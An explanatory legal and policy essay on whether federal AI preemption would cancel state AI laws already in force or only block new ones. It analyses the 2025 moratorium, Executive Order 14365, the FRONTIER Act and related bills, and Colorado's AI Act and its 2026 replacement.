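# Should federal AI preemption cancel existing state AI laws or only block new ones?

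## How a federal law can cancel, suspend or spare a state law already in force

Under federal preemption, federal law overrides state law. Since May 2025, Congress and the White House have tried several times to use it against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and each attempt has had to settle whether to cancel existing state laws or only block future ones. As of December 2026, no federal AI preemption statute exists. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main attempts of the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement.

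Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. This preemption takes three forms. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute which state laws it overrides. In field preemption, no clause does this, but the federal rules are so thorough that courts infer Congress meant to be the only regulator. Conflict preemption applies where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The law professor Ellen Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, pointed out that Congress had not substantively regulated AI, which left no basis for field or conflict preemption. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried to supply one with a policy statement, on which it sought comment in July 2026. Under that statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act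 would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and as of late November no court had ruled on the theory, Broadband Breakfast reported.

That leaves express preemption, where the outcome depends on the law's wording. Ambiguity tends to help the states, because courts have long presumed that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless it makes that purpose clear. But lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption clauses (Frazier and Thierer, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, 2025).

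A preemptive statute usually replaces state rules with a federal one, and the strictness of that federal rule can matter more than the age of the state law. However long it has been in force, a strict state law survives a federal floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, but not a federal ceiling, which is a standard that they may not exceed. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), a report by Nicole Alvarez for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, uses the Clean Air Act as its example of a floor.

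In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the requirement took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state laws and substituted a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, describe this as Congress reining in an outlier. A federal floor would have spared Vermont's law, but someone would then have to decide which of two laws is stricter. That is difficult when, for example, a state law requires more reporting and less auditing than the federal one.

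### The wording of the preemption clause

Congress can deny a state statute effect but cannot repeal it, and the verb in the preemption clause largely determines which statutes lose effect. A clause under which no state may "enact" a certain kind of law is most naturally read as a ban on future legislation, while "enforce" covers laws of any age. The 2025 moratorium, a ten-year bar that the House passed in May 2025 and the Senate removed in July, used only "enforce". Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads it as cutting off both existing frameworks and the possibility of new ones, though strictly a state could still have passed a law under that wording and only been barred from enforcing it. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 uses both verbs. Some statutes cover existing rules with a different phrase, such as the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, under which no state may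 "establish or continue in effect" device requirements that differ from the federal ones.

A drafter who wants a broad verb with a narrower effect can add a grandfather clause, which exempts laws already in force on a stated date. Exempting all of them produces prospective-only preemption, which blocks new laws and leaves the old ones alone. Congress did something close to this for one state in 1967, when it overrode state rules on vehicle emissions but grandfathered California's. The drafter has to define the cutoff carefully, because states often enact AI laws long before they take effect. Colorado's AI Act was signed in May 2024, but when Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025, it was not due to take effect until June 30, 2026. A federal law passed that month would have spared the act if it exempted statutes already "enacted", but preempted it if it exempted only those "in effect".

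A federal law that blocks "new" state AI rules is clearer if it gives a cutoff date. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Adam Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, asked Congress to pause "new AI regulations" and added that pre-existing laws would still apply to AI systems. Yet he counted Colorado's law, then almost a year old, among the new laws he wanted to limit. He seems to have meant laws specific to AI, whatever their date. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, also uses the word "new" and would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas.

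Carve-outs exempt state laws by subject instead of by date, so they protect future laws as well as existing ones. In the first version of his proposal, R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer accepted that education, insurance and law enforcement would need them. The carve-out that drafters use most often covers "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. A fraud statute clearly qualifies, but Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, finds little agreement beyond such easy cases. California's SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it places transparency duties specifically on AI companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made the copying easy. Older laws written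 without AI in mind can also be hard to classify if they burden AI more than other technologies. Bullock found no case law that helps much with these questions, and he expects courts to disagree.

Under the 2025 moratorium, a state could keep a requirement if it applied in the same way to non-AI systems performing comparable functions. The argument then becomes which functions count as comparable.

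The last choice is a sunset, the date on which a provision expires by its own terms. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on one such plan, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. While a temporary bar on enforcement runs, the state statute stays in the state's code. When the bar lapses, officials can enforce the statute again without a new vote, unless their legislature has repealed it. The Center for American Progress likewise describes a moratorium as a pause that does not permanently nullify existing laws, and distinguishes it from preemption proper on that ground. Goodman also denies that the 2025 moratorium was preemption, while Frazier and Thierer classify it as express preemption. Under either label, a state with an AI law on its books would have been unable to enforce it for ten years. Revival after so long is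 also worth little, because a law suspended in 2025 would have returned in 2035 to govern technology its drafters had never seen.

Much less is known about how a federal bar affects lawsuits under way, and penalties already incurred, on the day it begins. Congress can settle the matter in a sentence, as it did in the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998), which leaves alone any liability for taxes "accrued and enforced" before its enactment and any litigation then in progress over those taxes. None of the exceptions that Frazier and Thierer list for the 2025 moratorium covers such lawsuits or penalties. A state attorney general halfway through a case would have had to argue that seeking a judgment is not "enforcing" the law, an argument that seems likely to fail. It is also unclear how conduct during the suspension would be treated. A ten-year ban on enforcement does not, on its face, make that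 conduct lawful, so a state might try to punish it after the ban ended.

### The Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act, the precedent that supporters of an AI moratorium cite most, treated existing state laws differently from new ones. The act, which Congress enacted on October 21, 1998, forbids states and localities to "impose" taxes on internet access, as well as multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. Because a state imposes a tax again with every monthly bill, that word alone would have ended the access taxes that some states were already collecting.

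Section 1104 prevented that by exempting any tax on internet access that a state had "generally imposed and actually enforced" before October 1, 1998, three weeks before the Act became law. The tax had to be authorised by statute, and either the state had generally collected it on internet access charges or a public rule had given providers a reasonable chance to know that it applied to them. A tax that a legislature had passed but nobody had yet enforced got no protection, and neither did existing taxes that discriminated against electronic commerce. Applied to AI, this test would not protect any state law that had not yet taken effect.

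Seven states qualified for the exemption and were still using it when Congress debated its repeal: Hawaii, New Mexico, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin. The list is from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Repealing Internet Tax Freedom Act's "Grandfather Clause" Could Harm All States*, which estimated the revenue at stake at several hundred million dollars a year. The Center, which opposed the bill, read the clause as also protecting older taxes in every state that fell indirectly on internet providers, such as sales tax on servers and fibre-optic cable. Before the vote, it predicted that repeal would invite providers to challenge those taxes in court.

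The original ban was to last three years. Congress kept renewing it and in February 2016 made it permanent, while setting June 30, 2020, as the grandfather clause's final date, according to the timeline in the Multistate Tax Commission's *White Paper Section on Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2026). The Act therefore spared the old taxes for almost 22 years and then cancelled them, with more than four years' notice. States can enforce their laws again when a federal prohibition expires, but here the exemption expired, which ended the taxes it had protected. A 2007 amendment had already narrowed the exemption by preventing a state that had repealed its access tax more than two years earlier from reclaiming it.

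Thierer has said that he drew on this Act when he floated the moratorium idea in 2024, according to a press report reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. He cited the Act again to a House subcommittee in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*. *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, made the economic case. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, started from an estimate that state taxes raising broadband prices by 2.5 percent would have meant about five million fewer connections, and derived a gain to the economy of some $48 billion in 2014.

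The Center for American Progress answers that the Act covered one well-defined activity, taxation, with explicit guidelines and a sunset, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have reached employment, health care, housing and elections. Goodman adds that there was a strong case for treating internet transactions as inherently interstate, but not for treating an AI product made in Tennessee for Tennessee schools that way. The Center is right that the Act was narrower, but the Act is less clear than the Center suggests. The Multistate Tax Commission, an agency of state tax authorities, still finds "significant uncertainties" in the Act's reach after 28 years. No federal agency may issue guidance on it, and courts are still working out which products count as "similar" under its rule against discriminatory taxes.

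Thierer and CCIA hold up the Act as a model without mentioning its grandfather clause, and Alvarez and Goodman don't mention it in their replies. The clause is the part of the Act most relevant to laws already in force, and for two decades it protected them from cancellation. The 2025 moratorium had no equivalent. CCIA's growth figures come from a period when seven states, including Texas and Ohio, could keep taxing internet access, so they cannot show that the industry needed existing laws cancelled in order to thrive. Supporters of cancellation can fairly point out that the clause ended in 2020, but broadband had spread long before then.

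### Constitutional limits

How far Congress may go in blocking state law is in dispute, mostly because of *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision on sports betting. The Court struck down a federal provision that forbade states to authorise sports betting but did not itself prohibit the betting. Congress may regulate private actors, and contrary state law then gives way, but it may not order a state legislature to pass a law or to refrain from passing one. Lawyers call this limit the anticommandeering doctrine and derive it from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government.

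On this reading, the 2025 moratorium was legally vulnerable. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* calls it "not a close case" because the text regulated no private conduct and had no accompanying federal framework for AI. The Airline Deregulation Act also forbids states to legislate on airline fares, routes and services, but the Court read it as giving airlines a federal right to operate free of such state laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins likewise read *Murphy* as requiring an accompanying federal scheme that regulates private conduct.

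Jared Riggs disagrees in *Moratoria After Murphy*. The Court warned against being misled by how Congress phrases a preemption clause, so the words "no State may" do not by themselves make a clause unconstitutional. He writes that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because the federal scheme beside it was too thin. A scheme would not make a real command to the states constitutional anyway. Congress regulated gun sales heavily, but the Court still struck down its attempt to conscript state officers in *Printz v. United States*. Both sides accept that a federal right for private actors is enough for valid preemption, but they disagree about whether a bare ban on state enforcement creates one.

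A ban on new state laws alone looks more vulnerable on this point than a rule that displaces old and new laws together. In Riggs's example, California forbids students to use AI to write essays, Congress then imposes a moratorium on new state laws, and Montana afterwards passes the same prohibition as California. Students may then use AI to write essays in Montana but not in California, so it is hard to name any conduct that federal law has made a right. A rule that voided both laws would not have this problem.

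Riggs replies that ordinary preemption does not always protect particular conduct either. Airlines remain subject to state laws on contracts and racial discrimination even where those laws affect fares or services. The airline statute gives them a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law, and Congress could define the kind by date. His reply is persuasive, but no court has adopted it for an AI moratorium, and judges would have to recognise a right that varies from state to state depending on when each passed its laws. The extra risk from a cutoff date is real but probably small. The more serious objection, that Congress has not regulated anyone, applied in full to the 2025 text, which covered both old and new laws. The betting statute struck down in *Murphy* did exempt states that already allowed sports betting, but the Court's reasoning did not rest on that exemption.

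The Internet Tax Freedom Act is weaker support for a ban on state AI laws than its age suggests. Goodman reports that some scholars think *Murphy* would invalidate even a tax ban like this one, though state courts in Virginia and Arizona were still deciding cases under the Act in 2022 and 2023. Riggs suggests that Congress lower the risk by drafting the ban as an immunity from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a certain date. That wording would also partly settle how the law treats conduct during a suspension.

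Congress can offer states money with conditions instead of commanding them. Such a condition leaves an enacted state law valid, and the state chooses between keeping the law and taking the money. Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy* cites *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), under which a condition becomes unlawful coercion when a state has no choice but to accept it. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review explains that Congress must also authorise the condition, relate it to the purpose of the grant and state it clearly enough for states to make an informed choice. The president cannot supply a missing condition by executive order. That limit is relevant to the order of December 2025, which made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme.

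Careless drafting can also turn a funding condition into a prohibition. When senators tied the 2025 moratorium to BEAD, their text still provided that no recipient "may enforce" a law regulating AI. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that private parties could probably have sued to enforce that ban, so a state that took the money might have faced a company's lawsuit over its AI law as well as the loss of its grant.

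## What each federal proposal would have done to existing laws

### The 2025 moratorium

The moratorium was a short provision in H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", President Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote on May 22, 2025. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from acting to "enforce" any law limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Frazier and Thierer quote a broad definition of automated decision systems, which covers any computational process whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision. A state rule for résumé-screening software would therefore have become unenforceable, as would one for chatbots.

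States could still have enforced some existing laws, including technology-neutral laws and those whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI. They could also have charged AI companies reasonable, cost-based fees. Because technology-neutral provisions would have remained enforceable, a single statute might have survived in part. In Frazier and Thierer's example, a state keeps its general privacy act but loses an amendment that requires impact assessments only from AI companies. Congress offered no federal AI rules in exchange. Supporters replied that consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law already covered many of the harms.

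The main Republican sponsors were Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee that wrote the text, Representative Jay Obernolte of California, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. They argued that a patchwork of state rules would raise costs, hurt small companies most and weaken the United States against China. Cruz compared the pause with Washington's light regulation of the early internet. Supporters often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that legislators introduced in the first five months of 2025, nearly all in the states. Those bills were proposals, so they are a better reason to block new laws than to suspend existing ones. But companies have to comply with the laws already in force, so a sponsor who wanted uniform rules had little reason to exempt those laws.

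Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A plain ban on enforcing state laws was vulnerable under that rule, so Cruz made it a condition of receiving BEAD money, and the Senate parliamentarian accepted the approach. A state would have lost the power to enforce its AI laws for ten years only if it took the money. Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to a new $500 million, but Democrats feared that the wording put the whole $42 billion programme at risk. For a state that accepted, the effect on enacted laws would have been much the same as under the House text. The Center for American Progress concluded that either version would have blocked most AI laws wherever it applied, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy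 group that favours AI regulation, warned that both versions put enacted laws in jeopardy.

Populist Republicans objected because they supported states' rights and distrusted technology companies. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for H.R. 1 but said afterwards that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would oppose the bill if it came back with the provision still in it. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri offered to work with Democrats to remove it. Democrats objected mainly that Congress was blocking state protections without providing any of its own. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the Senate version would force states to choose between broadband and protecting consumers from AI.

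Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, decided the matter. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act to protect musicians from voice cloning. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The exemptions were defined by subject, so they covered both existing and future laws. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law written in response to AI would often burden AI more than anything else, so this condition could have removed the exemption from the kind of laws Blackburn wanted to protect.

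Critics made that point immediately, and Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. She said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed federal ones, such as her Kids Online Safety Act. She joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 before dawn on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

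The margin of the Senate vote overstates opposition to the pause. Cruz voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed, as did other Republicans who had been ready to accept it days earlier. The vote was on one text, so it gives little guidance on how senators would treat a narrower bill or one that spared enacted laws.

### The executive order and the White House framework

Trump joined the push for preemption in November 2025, writing in a post that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republicans tried and failed to add the moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

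On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law or bar a state from enforcing one. To displace a state law without a new statute, the administration has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The order therefore directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge such laws in court. Because federal courts decide only live disputes, and a pending bill has not yet harmed anyone, these lawsuits mainly reach laws that states have already enacted.

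The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It singled out laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that compel disclosures in ways that might breach the First Amendment. A listed law remains valid, but it becomes a target for the task force and can cost the state its BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid for its broadband networks. A state that passes an onerous law in the future risks the same loss.

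Finally, the order asked White House advisers to draft a preemption statute for Congress. It told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or rules on how state governments buy and use AI. These exemptions limit only the proposed legislation, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

Colorado was the main test. The order had criticised its AI Act by name, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both challenged the law in court. The legislature rewrote the act before any judge ruled on those suits. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mostly on notices to consumers, on May 14, 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported. The administration was thus rid of a law it disliked without having to prove it unlawful. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, because Polis had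 supported the moratorium in 2025 and Colorado had already postponed the act once. At the end of November 2026, the task force had not yet obtained a court ruling, and the FTC's policy statement was still a proposal.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that called on Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard." Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability without creating a new federal rulemaking agency. States would keep control of zoning for AI infrastructure and of their own use of AI, according to Law360. They would also keep their authority over child safety, including AI-generated abuse material, according to the National Law Review.

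The White House framework has no operative clause, so its effect on enacted laws would depend on how the statute was drafted. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a broad ban on state regulation of "AI development" could make rules in Colorado and California unenforceable. According to Just Security, the White House had a clear list of targets, headed by state safety laws for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Neither account suggests a grandfather clause for existing laws. The administration objected to laws already on the books, so a statute that spared them would not have addressed its complaint.

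Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* reported that the White House wanted a law by the end of the year. By then Blackburn had released her own 291-page draft, the first legislative text for a federal framework according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. Resistance again came from both parties. Morgan Lewis' *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* names Hawley and Deborah Ross, a Democratic representative from North Carolina, among those who defended state safeguards.

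Blackburn and the White House also discussed a trade. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, described a rumoured package in which the administration would accept several of her bills on children's safety and digital likenesses. In return it would get "subject-matter" preemption, which would block state laws only on the topics the package covers. State laws on other topics would survive, whether existing or new. The negotiators did not disclose how much state regulation the package would block within the topics it covers.

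### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would prevent states for three years from "establishing, continuing in effect, or enforcing" any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The phrase "continuing in effect" covers laws already enacted, so existing laws of this kind would also be unenforceable for those three years.

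The draft exempted generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after a company deploys a model, such as how it offers a product to the public. The scope of the phrase "specifically regulating" was unclear, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, could not find it in any existing preemption statute. Some commentators thought it covered only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expected courts to look at what a law does instead of how its drafters labelled it. He relied on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Under that approach, a state chatbot law would be at risk of preemption if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

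Unlike the moratorium, this draft supplied federal rules to replace the state ones. Frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, report serious incidents and, if large enough, submit to audits by licensed independent organisations every six months. Much of this was copied from the state laws that the draft would suspend. The federal rules were stricter in some respects, since neither California nor New York had a comparable audit system, but looser in others. New York and Illinois gave companies 72 hours to report a critical incident, while the draft allowed 15 days unless somebody faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

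Bullock describes the deal as a trade in which Obernolte accepted real federal oversight and Trahan accepted broad preemption. Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months. Trahan wrote that she joined him because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the two sponsors called the draft the start of a national conversation. The House Democrats' AI commission responded that the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment".

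### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the sponsors, Trahan and Obernolte, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the change as a response to critics, with preemption now limited to the catastrophic risks that the bill regulates.

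Under section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about frontier risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States keep their generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules for their own procurement. Because the bar applies to obligations, a state statute could lose its reporting duties but keep provisions outside the three areas.

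Whether enacted laws survive depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. A state could argue that it means enacted after the federal act takes effect. This is the more natural reading of the word by itself, and the presumption against preemption would support it. Under this reading, California could keep enforcing SB 53 but could not add to it.

The rest of the clause suggests that it covers existing laws too. Section 9 has no cutoff date or grandfather clause, and it bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. "New" could mean additional to the duties that developers would otherwise have, in which case an old state law that adds such duties would be preempted too. The sponsors plainly intended this result. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that the clause "is aimed at" state frontier-safety statutes and gives SB 53, New York's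 RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. All three legislatures had passed those measures before the bill appeared, so a clause that blocked only future laws would not reach them.

Enacted laws in the three areas would therefore probably be preempted. But a sponsor's summary is not part of the statute, and a judge who gives it little weight could still rule for the states. A sentence in the bill specifying by date which laws it preempts would remove the doubt.

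States could also lose existing rules before the federal ones are due. Section 9 has no delayed start and no sunset, but large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework and undergo their first compliance audit. During that year, California could be unable to enforce its own framework requirement while the federal one was not yet due. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the market for independent verification would take years to build. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, finds nothing that ties preemption to the federal duties, so if a court struck those duties down, the states might remain barred with no federal rule in force.

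Parts of section 9 also seem broader than their headings. The clause on "frontier AI incident reporting" covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophic harm. The federal reporting duty applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A state that required the maker of a small medical model to report safety failures might therefore lose that rule, with no federal rule to replace it. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised a similar concern about laws that protect patients and consumers.

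Where the federal duties apply, violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each per day. State attorneys general may opt in to enforce the duties, and the Commerce Secretary may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours, the same as in New York and Illinois.

### The turn towards a federal floor

The House referred the bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in August one of the bill's Democratic cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained. Senate talks in August involved Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, but had not produced a statute by December.

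The November elections changed the bargaining. On November 19, Trahan published a revised summary that called for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. This would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one. An outline for a separate SAFE AI Act, dated the same day, would do the same. Under either proposal, California could keep SB 53 if it was stricter than the federal act, and could pass an even stricter law in 2028.

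Penalties show how hard it could be to tell which law is stricter. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the FRONTIER Act allows $1 million per violation per day. New York's maximum is higher for a repeat violation that lasts one day, but the federal penalty could soon exceed it if the violation continued. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws provision by provision or as a whole.

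Trahan's revision is so far a summary of intentions. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

| Proposal | Effect on laws already passed | Main exemptions | Length of the bar | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable | Technology-neutral laws; laws that ease AI deployment | 10 years | None |
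| Senate version, June 2025 | Unenforceable in states that take the BEAD money | Similar to the House text | 10 years | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | As in the Senate version, with more exemptions | Child safety, likeness and deceptive practices, absent an undue burden on AI | 5 years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Valid unless a court rules otherwise; may cost a state BEAD money | None that limit the lawsuits | No bar | None |
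| White House framework, March 2026 | Dependent on drafting; frontier safety laws the likely targets | Child safety, zoning, states' own use of AI | Left to Congress | A "minimally burdensome" standard |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Suspended if they specifically regulate model development | General laws; post-deployment activity | 3 years | Transparency, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably unenforceable in three areas | General laws, AI users, minors, procurement | No sunset | Transparency, incident reports, audits, emergency orders |
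| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stronger laws survive; weaker ones give way | Any stricter state law, old or new | Not yet in bill text | A federal floor |

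## Which enacted state laws were at risk

States enacted 99 AI-related laws in 2024 and 61 more by mid-May 2025, according to MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025). In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) examined 16 enacted laws and judged that the 2025 moratorium, the broadest of the federal texts, would likely void six, might void eight and would probably spare two. The six include a 2019 Illinois law that requires employers to tell job applicants when AI will assess their video interviews. The eight include Texas's general privacy act, which lets residents opt out of automated profiling. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists 17 states that grant that right, including Tennessee.

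Haykel and Cantwell both criticised the moratorium but disagreed about its reach. New Hampshire bars its agencies from using AI to manipulate or discriminate against the public. Haykel thought this law was safe because it does not appear to regulate interstate commerce, while Cantwell thought the state could not enforce it against agencies using commercial AI products. They also differed over deepfake laws with criminal penalties. The House text exempted those penalties, but Haykel noticed that the Senate version had dropped the exemption.

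### Colorado

Supporters of preemption made the Colorado AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, their main example. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as a person's job, home, loan or medical care. Developers of these systems and companies that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies using them also had to run a risk-management programme, complete impact assessments, notify consumers in advance and explain the decisions afterwards.

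Colorado's AI Act was the first American law to place broad duties on both developers and deployers of AI, according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*. Its focus on algorithmic discrimination also made it a political target. The December 2025 executive order accused Colorado of making companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the act did not expressly require this, though it did require measures against algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department alleged that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups such as races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination intended to advance diversity.

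The act had doubters in Colorado too. Governor Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators tried to amend it in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session that August, but failed both times and settled for moving the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis then asked a group that included technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The resulting bill, SB 189, passed the state Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and replaced the 2024 act before it took effect.

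SB 189 drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. A company must tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to describe the technology's role, and they may correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review. Developers must give their business customers documentation on matters such as intended uses and categories of training data. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem before enforcement.

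The duties are lighter, but they apply to more technology. Marmor and colleagues note that the new definition covers software that makes no inferences, such as a program that checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range. This might have helped Colorado under the 2025 moratorium, which spared requirements that applied in the same way to comparable non-AI systems. But the moratorium also explicitly covered automated decision systems, so Colorado could easily have lost that argument.

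SB 189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Colorado cannot yet enforce it. Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law. Three days later, the court approved a pause that xAI and Colorado's attorney general had both requested. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), the attorney general may not open a case or an investigation under the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same session. The pause covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI can file until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.

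The order therefore appears to protect companies permanently for what they do during the pause, even if Colorado later wins. The court has not ruled on the merits. The pause was still in place in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), and on November 20 *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the start date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

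Colorado's revision weakens the case for federal cancellation, because the state removed the duties that businesses found most burdensome before any company had to comply with them. Utah also narrowed its AI law in 2025, Texas softened its bill before passing it, and Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill. But Colorado took two years and finished while a federal lawsuit was pending, so its revision is poor evidence that states will fix their laws without outside pressure.

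In its proposed policy statement, the FTC wrote that Colorado's revised law "poses many of the same concerns", and it objected particularly to the liability provisions, Arnold & Porter reported. Those provisions mostly apply the state's existing anti-discrimination law to automated decisions. Every major preemption bill so far has exempted generally applicable laws, so much of that liability would probably have survived a federal statute as well.

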